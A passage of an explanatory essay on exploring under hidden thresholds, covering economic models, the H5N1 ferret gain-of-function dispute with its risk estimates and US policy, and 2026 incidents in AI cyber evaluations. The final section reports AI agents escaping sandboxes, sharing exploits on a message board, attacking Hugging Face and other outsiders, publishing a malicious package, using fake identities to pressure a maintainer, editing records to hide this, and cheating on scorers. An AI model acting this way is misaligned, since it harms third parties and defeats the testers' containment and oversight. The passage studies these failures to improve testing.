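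Each official in this model takes office with the same fixed belief p that the danger is already present, and ignores what years of survival have shown. The true initial probability is q. A planner with a full memory would choose

x = ζ + W′(X) + q′(X) / (1 − q(X)) × (W(X) − φ(X)),

where W is the expected value of the future and φ is its value if the danger is in fact already present. The last term is negative. It accounts for the effect of today's action on how much time survival will have had to prove anything by the time the stock reaches a given level. Officials who start afresh leave this term out, and as a result they tend to do too much early on.

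Now suppose that a constitution can fix the action for a very short time at the start. The best fixed action is

x = x₀ + (p − q) / (1 − p) × (W₀′ − φ₀′),

where x₀ is what the first official would have chosen and W₀′ and φ₀′ are the slopes of the officials' own W and φ at the start. Guillouet and Martimort proved that the last bracket is negative when the higher threshold is either near enough or far enough away. If p is greater than q, the rule should therefore cap early actions. This may seem backwards, because these officials are too pessimistic. But pessimists of this kind think that the damage is probably done, and so they see little point in restraint.

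The same formula provides an argument against precaution. If officials are too confident that the threshold is still ahead, p is less than q and the best rule is a minimum level of activity, which Guillouet and Martimort call a reverse precautionary principle. The direction of the rule depends on which mistake officials make, which can't be determined from the model. The proof also covers only a very brief cap and leaves out thresholds at intermediate distances. The model is more convincing as a reason for keeping good records. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, which remember what past survival has shown, should have less need for blunt caps.

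The other models support precaution for different reasons. In Diekert's model, the planner should stay at the present level when it is already valuable. In Liski and Salanié's, the planner should retreat temporarily when recent steps may have done damage that can still be reduced. None of these models supports a permanent ban on every step that has not been proved safe.

### Telling a hidden threshold from a graded danger

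All these models assume that there is no warning of the danger. Diekert left early-warning signs to later work, but in practice a tester first needs to know whether there are any.

If the salt level in a reservoir's deepest wells stays flat as users draw more water, the threshold may be far away, or it may be close and give no warning. The best evidence about which is true comes from similar reservoirs that have already collapsed. If their wells turned salty beforehand, and the wells of reservoirs that survived heavy use did not, a flat reading is reassuring.

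Such records are usually short. If 20 reservoirs have collapsed and all of them gave a warning, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of collapses come without one. The records also need to show how long before the collapse the warning appeared and whether stopping then prevented the collapse.

Understanding the mechanism can help when there are few past cases. Guillouet and Martimort describe the sudden jump in their model as an approximation of a risk that rises smoothly but very fast. Many thresholds that seem to give no warning may likewise have a narrow warning zone just below them. Whether a tester notices the zone then depends on step size. If the zone is 0.05 wide, a tester taking steps of 0.2 will land in it before crossing the threshold only about a quarter of the time, while one taking steps of 0.05 always will.

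This gives small steps a value they lack in Diekert's model. Suppose there is an even chance that the reservoir has such a zone. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 in one step still causes a collapse about half the time, but going in steps of 0.05 and stopping at the first sign of salt cuts that to roughly a quarter. The users give up some water by going slowly, and they must wait long enough after each step for the salt to show.

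## Making viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics

The users of a reservoir can stop before they reach its threshold, but a virus may evolve to spread more easily whether or not anyone studies it. In the early 2000s, the bird flu virus H5N1 killed around 60% of the people known to have caught it. It rarely spread from person to person, and virologists did not know how much it would have to change to do so easily. Two teams tried to find out by making versions that spread between mammals. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

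### The ferret experiments

Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both teams had US government funding, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes. Both used ferrets, which develop many of the same flu symptoms as people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams wanted to find genetic markers of spread between mammals so that health authorities could look for them in circulating viruses.

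At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier reported that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets through the air. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kawaoka's team used a different type of experiment and also concluded that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that the genetic changes in Fouchier's virus had all appeared in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so such a virus might already have been evolving in nature.

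Watching natural strains could not settle whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals. As long as no strain did, the virus might have been unable to, or it might not have done so yet, and flu experts disagreed about which was more likely. Only making such a virus could definitively prove that one could exist. A failed attempt would have proved much less, because some other combination of changes might still have worked.

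The proof also applied only to ferrets. Peter Palese, a flu researcher, pointed out that ferrets are an imperfect model for humans and concluded that nobody yet knew whether H5N1 could spread efficiently between people. An experiment could answer that only by infecting people, so the ferret test was a dangerous proxy.

When the teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against it. The board feared that someone might use the details to make a weapon. Its advice came too late to affect the risk of an accident, since both viruses already existed. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted more than eight months. Both papers came out that year.

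### What the results were supposed to be good for

Knowing that H5N1 can adapt to mammals is useful in practice only if it changes what people do. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, saw no sign that it had. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine and planning for a pandemic before the experiments, and responsible governments had reason to do so whether or not a laboratory could produce the virus.

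The ferret experiments had a more practical benefit for surveillance. Virologists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples from there carried markers identified in the experiments. They also used markers to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu. The results therefore changed decisions, but Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, found no evidence that the decisions were better as a result. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, so there was no way to check whether the strains CDC singled out were more dangerous than others.

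Markers can also mislead, because the same genetic change may have different effects in different strains. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known markers. If health authorities had been looking for that marker in the pandemic virus's ancestors, they might have focused on other viruses.

The benefit for vaccines depends on the same ability to predict. If markers reliably showed which bird viruses were close to causing a pandemic, manufacturers could make vaccines against those first. Salzberg (2014), who had co-founded a project that sequenced more than 10,000 flu samples, told the advisory board in *NSABB Public Comment* that there was no evidence that the research helped with prediction, vaccine design or surveillance. Fouchier held that the research already had substantial public health benefits, and that its longer-term aim was to understand, predict and prevent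 pandemics.

The research might also have benefits that nobody has thought of. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this but reply that the same is true of whatever else the money would pay for. They think funders should compare a full programme of flu research that includes these experiments with an equally funded one that does other work instead.

### What safer work can show

The Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, allows experiments that endanger life only if no safer method can provide the same benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that the H5N1 experiments failed this test because other approaches would do more for surveillance and vaccines at less risk. The argument's strength depends on the question a researcher wants to answer.

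| Safer work | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting samples from birds, farm animals and patients | Which strains exist and whom they infect | What a strain that has not yet evolved would do |
| Comparing natural strains that spread between people with those that do not | Which genetic differences go with spread | Whether those differences would have the same effect in H5N1 |
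| Studying single viral proteins, which cannot reproduce | How a change affects one step of an infection | Whether a complete virus would spread through the air |
| Testing natural strains in ferrets | Whether an existing strain already spreads between mammals | How close the other strains are to doing so |
| Developing vaccines that work against many strains | How to protect people without predicting the next strain | Whether H5N1 can adapt |

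None of this work can prove that H5N1 is able to adapt, so the experiments had no substitute for answering that question. But in preparing for a pandemic, a vaccine that worked against many strains would help whichever one came next, while a marker helps only if it points to the right strain. No such vaccine existed when Lipsitch and Galvani wrote, though, and money spent developing one might have produced nothing.

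The value of the ferret results and the danger of the viruses both depend on how similar ferrets are to people. Fouchier later argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly between humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that this undercut his case for the research. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter of what they had estimated, a level they still considered exceptionally high. But three out of four warnings based on the markers would lead health authorities to focus on the wrong strain.

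Their conclusion that such errors could cancel the benefit, or even turn it into a harm, goes too far. If only one natural strain in a thousand were dangerous, a marker that was right one time in four would be very useful. But nobody knows how rare dangerous strains are or how often the marker is right. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, which compared 240 estimates from ferrets and people, found that flu types that spread well among ferrets tend to spread well among people, although the ferret experiments are too small to classify a strain with confidence. This finding is a reason both to think the experiments are useful and to take the danger of the viruses seriously.

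### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger by multiplying five numbers:

expected deaths per year = infections per year × chance that an infection spreads worldwide × share of people infected × world population × share of infected people who die.

For the first number, they used accident records from biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four safety levels. US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins had four laboratory-acquired infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. A second set of records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), lists three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

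They put the chance that one infection starts a pandemic at 5% to 60%. One source was a simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which gave about 10% to 20%. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% of those infected, for a greatly weakened virus, and 60%, as in known human cases of H5N1, would die. For one laboratory working for one year, the lowest and highest inputs give

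0.002 × 0.05 × 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 1,700 deaths

0.002 × 0.60 × 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.9 million deaths.

The article's published range for the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. It puts the toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure must be a slip, because the article's inputs work out to 17 million, which fits its other totals. Based on the NIAID records, the expected toll is between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

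These averages combine a small chance of a pandemic, 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, with an enormous number of deaths. In almost every year, a given laboratory would cause no pandemic. Most of the range in expected deaths comes from the death rate, which varies by a factor of 60.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that general accident records are a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory. His staff handled the virus only through gloves built into airtight cabinets. They worked in pairs with animals, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any possible exposure. He started from the US records, counting only viral infections, and found none in 70,000 person-years. He treated this as a rate below one per 70,000 person-years, then reduced it for each precaution.

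| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby, using NIAID records | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per person per year, before special precautions | 1% | 1 in 70,000 | 700 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | no reduction | divided by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccination prevents infection | no reduction | multiplied by 0.35 | 3 times |
| Drugs prevent infection | no reduction | multiplied by 0.2 | 5 times |
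| Chance that an infection spreads, before precautions | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | none |
| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | no reduction | divided by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | no reduction | divided by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no reduction | divided by 2 | 2 times |
| Chance of a pandemic per person per year | 0.05% to 0.6% | 0.25 to 3 in a trillion | 2 billion times |

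Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory. At the upper end of his range, they would cause an outbreak beyond the laboratory about once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The gap between his figure and the estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory is smaller, but it is still a factor of about 40 million.

### Which inputs to believe

The difference in the first row of the table comes from how the two sides counted. Daniel Rozell, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, noted that Fouchier otherwise started from the same data as his critics. Many of the people in Fouchier's 70,000 person-years had permission to enter a laboratory but may have spent little time there. The NIAID figure counts hours of actual work, but it is based on only three infections, and the records go back to 1982.

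Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that even with no recorded infections, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They added that laboratory infections with viruses had occurred in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that many infections go unreported.

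Fouchier also cited a decade of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection. Even if those studies amounted to 100 laboratory-years, they would rule out only infection rates above about 3% a year.

Fouchier's reductions include factors of 10, 100 and 100, which together make his risk estimate 100,000 times smaller. He called the factor of 10 an assumption and acknowledged that nobody had measured how well individual safety measures work. For the reduction in virus shedding, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100. They also argued that he had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the historical records had also been vaccinated or treated.

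Multiplying the reductions can also understate the risk, because several precautions can fail together. Quarantine and antiviral drugs help only if someone notices the exposure, and vaccinating staff does not protect people elsewhere. In three incidents the CDC disclosed in 2014, dangerous material left a high-security laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated.

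If one infection in ten started with an unvaccinated person outside the laboratory who didn't know they had been exposed, reduced shedding and quarantine would lower the average chance of spread by a factor of about 10 instead of 10,000, however well they worked in the other nine cases. Fouchier's estimate would then change from once in 33 billion years to once in 33 million years.

A pandemic once in 33 million years is still a negligible risk, so the conclusion depends mainly on how often people get infected. With the NIAID rate of 1% and the same weaker protection against spread, ten full-time workers would start a pandemic about once in 330 to 4,000 years. Fouchier's figure is therefore far more precise than the evidence supports, and the higher estimates make too little allowance for his precautions.

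The two sides also disagreed about how many people would die. Fouchier considered a 60% death rate unrealistic because mild human cases go unrecorded, and noted that no ferret that caught the virus through the air had died. There were only six such ferrets, though, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that the true death rate could still be as high as 46%.

### The study the government commissioned

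In 2014 the US government paused funding for this work and asked for an independent assessment. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, hired Gryphon Scientific to do it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the assessment's main estimates. Each year, there was a 0.002% to 0.1% chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. An escaped natural flu strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives an average of 80 to 80,000 deaths a year, though this is only a rough guide because laboratory-made strains may differ from natural ones.

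The upper figure for a pandemic matches the highest estimate that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for one laboratory, but it covers the whole country. The company's estimates are therefore lower than theirs if several laboratories do such work. The company's estimates are still far higher than Fouchier's. By his estimate, a thousand laboratories like his would together cause one outbreak every 33 million years.

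*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles the company's figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that the research causes a pandemic somewhere in the world. Fouchier had argued that nature is a far greater danger, because flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. On these figures, the research would increase that danger by about 0.5% to 25%. A modest improvement in surveillance might justify the lower figure, but nobody has demonstrated a benefit large enough to justify the upper one.

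Better estimates would need better data on accidents. After the study, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who both worked at Gryphon Scientific, called for basic research on laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*. Such research is cheaper and safer than the disputed experiments, and its results could change the decision about them.

### From a pause to a ban

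US policy has changed five times since the dispute began, and each version is a different rule for deciding when researchers may explore.

| Rule | What it covers | What happens to the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals | No new federal funding until the government has a new policy |
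| 2017 guidance | Work likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | Government reviewers consider each project before funding it |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Special review, strictest for extinct pathogens |
| May 2025 order | Work that may count as dangerous gain-of-function research | Suspension until a new policy is in place |
| July 2026 policy | Work with any harmful biological agent that may lead to one of seven outcomes | Ban on federal funding, with independent review of borderline projects |

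The 2014 pause stopped the experiments while the government gathered information about their risks. It affected perhaps 18 NIH projects, but not disease surveillance, vaccine development or most tests on natural strains. Because the pause was this limited, Lipsitch and Inglesby supported it, reasoning that waiting would do little harm and a risk study could improve the decision.

From 2017, reviewers weighed each project's benefits and risks and asked whether safer methods could answer the same question. This lets valuable work continue, but it requires the kind of risk estimate on which Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of millions. Fouchier's estimate was the lower one, and almost every decision would depend on which estimate the reviewer accepted.

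The 2024 policy extended the reviews to more studies, partly because of concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

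President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 suspended research again, under a broader definition than in 2014. The version that NIH applied, given in University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covered research on any agent that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts thought that its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies.

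*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so an accident with it would be very different from the escape of a new flu virus.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one listed outcome. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming, the economy or the environment. The seven outcomes are:

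1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

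The first outcome includes making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The H5N1 experiments would probably fall under the fourth and fifth outcomes, because both teams set out to make a bird virus spread between mammals.

The government will not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous research. It also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", or with certain institutions and people abroad. If a project only has the potential to meet the definition, the government may fund it after a review.

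1. The lead scientist judges whether the project could meet the definition and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the research institution make a first assessment of risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for preventing the research from becoming dangerous.
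4. A single independent body for the whole government reviews both and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. Its members include experts in biology, medicine, laboratory safety, ethics and national security.
5. The funding agency makes the decision.

The independent body can also check up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. Agencies can request a faster review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.

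If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the scientist has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their funding and be excluded from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The stopping rule limits further work with a dangerous organism, but it applies only after the organism exists.

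Scientists may still design organisms on a computer, with or without AI, unless the work involves one of the restricted countries, institutions or people. The policy applies when scientists propose to build what they have designed. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a government group will monitor developments involving both AI and biology. Privately funded work is also outside the ban, but institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any such work they do.

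### Arguments about the ban

Supporters of the ban think some experiments are too dangerous to leave to case-by-case judgement. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the ban as a way to protect American lives and national security. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) argues in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective ones, and that an impartial review will restore public trust. It adds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

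*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy also no longer depends on a list of known pathogens. This is an advantage because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. However, scientists now have to predict what an experiment will produce, and they often run experiments because they can't predict the results.

The policy gives little help with borderline cases. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome leads to a ban, while a "non-trivial likelihood" leads to a review. The policy doesn't define either term numerically, so an experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible could fall under either. A footnote adds that officials should weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a ban was supposed to remove. Lipsitch, who has long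 wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to be too restrictive, and warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that its broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. That would reduce the chance of an accident, but the evidence about how much is no better than when Fouchier had to guess.

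Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Whatever the intention, the penalties could have that effect. A scientist may lose five years of funding for wrongly declaring a project harmless but faces no penalty for dropping a useful one, so scientists have a reason to avoid even safe work that comes close to what the policy restricts.

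Much depends on how agencies interpret the terms. They had 120 days from 20 July 2026 to publish their guidance, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still advised researchers to watch for it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the guidance has been published and the independent body is in place.

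## Cyber tests of AI models that reached real targets in 2026

Unlike a flu virus in a laboratory, an AI model in a hacking test may search for a way out, because testers have told it to break into computer systems. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had attacked real people or companies. They were OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers. All three had switched safeguards off for the tests, but the models reached the internet in a different way each time.

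### Why testers switch safeguards off

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. Developers usually release models with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous use. If testers left these on, a low score might mean only that the classifiers had worked. A criminal who got around them would then have a more capable tool than anyone expected.

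Testers may allow internet access for the same reason. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, who would be online. The agents it tested (models that work by themselves over many steps) also had to download tools. Limits on computing power can hide ability too, and AISI found that raising them changes how difficult a task an agent can solve.

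Each restriction that makes a test safer can also make the model look weaker than it is. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so if they underestimate the model, they may release it with too few.

Testers of biological risk must use proxy tests because they cannot let a model help make a real weapon. Hacking looks easier to test directly, because testers can build a computer network, let the model attack it, and delete the network afterwards. This is safe only if the model cannot reach any other computers.

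### OpenAI: agents that broke out

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI (2026) stated that the agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server. They escaped by exploiting flaws in that server, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

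OpenAI later published a technical report with the following timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another on the server. By 26 May some have used it to reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this activity. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run does not have to stop. |
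| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the takeover and shut the server down. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research network. The resulting alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the Hugging Face attack and stop the tests. |
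| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public. |

Warning signs escalated over more than six weeks, whereas the volunteers in Rennes had no such gradual warning. By 27 June, the staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. A rule that ended any test in which an agent acted outside its sandbox would have stopped ExploitGym two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

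OpenAI responded to the second alert by closing the weaknesses it had found and removing the login that many agents shared, but a day after the tests resumed, agents were using another weakness. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

About 1,200 agents used the new board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI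 recognised the models as its own.

Sharing discoveries made the agents much harder to contain. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

A second, equally strong barrier would cut this chance to about 0.1% if each agent had to get through both barriers alone. But if the first agent to succeed shows the others how, all 1,200 can try the second barrier, and the chance that at least one gets through both is 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49%.

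Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of these tasks were impossible because some software flaws cannot be exploited.

The main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The longer agents reasoned about a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI let some of them reason far longer than its products allow.

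OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag that an agent had not obtained through the intended flaw. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. METR's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the agents' messages and explains why they went on after they had the flags. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all its own cyber evaluations.

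### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

Anthropic also meant to keep its tests off the internet. It told the models in their prompts that they had no access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic has identified four incidents, which cover seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
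- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. All four runs in this incident attacked the same company.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
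- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them exposed login details, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The test no longer had any working containment, and the damage stayed small because outsiders had taken precautions.

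No alarm had revealed these attacks. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). That search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company didn't find the fourth attack, from January, until August, while gathering records for METR.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A meaningful rate would divide the seven runs by the number of hacking tests with an open connection. The 481 million total is too large for this because the search deliberately included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

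### AISI: access given on purpose

AISI deliberately allowed agents internet access and switched off the classifiers while it compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

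Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, but with so few runs, their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

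The attacks began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents broke through the barriers | A mistake left it open | Testers allowed it |
| Known extent | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Seven runs in four incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
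| How the tester found out | An alert on its own network | A search of old transcripts | An alert about outgoing data |
| Time from attack to recognition | Nine days | About seven months for the oldest | Three days |

A faulty prompt and missing instructions both contributed to the failure at AISI. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told them to stay within the simulated network or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well would need such instructions.

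The institute also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The most useful lesson in its report is that the risk could grow without anyone making a new decision, because the permission given to weaker models carried over to each new one.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised AISI for trying to think the problem through and compared such agents to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way (Inside AI Policy, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The comparison fits AISI's first explanation, that the agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, but doesn't show whether the agent had noticed that the people were real.

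### What earlier audits had missed

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September, after its researchers had run several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

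They first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received from the internet, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model could recognise the evidence. But while pursuing the task in the original run, it had clearly concluded that the system was real after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and strengthened the evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with publishing in about 45%. When the results included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to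 upload it.

Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when it had taken one step after the reminder, and in 40% after three steps, but it never stopped without a reminder. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour test may therefore have lost much of its effect by the time the model needs to follow it.

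Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and pursued its task even when this could cause harm. Audits before release had found milder forms of both faults. Another model, Claude Fable 5, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no intended solution within its limits, and its audits had not shown that the faults could be so severe.

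OpenAI found part of the cause in training. When it reviewed its research model's past reasoning, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding system had increased as training went on. Nobody had been measuring this increase as it happened. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

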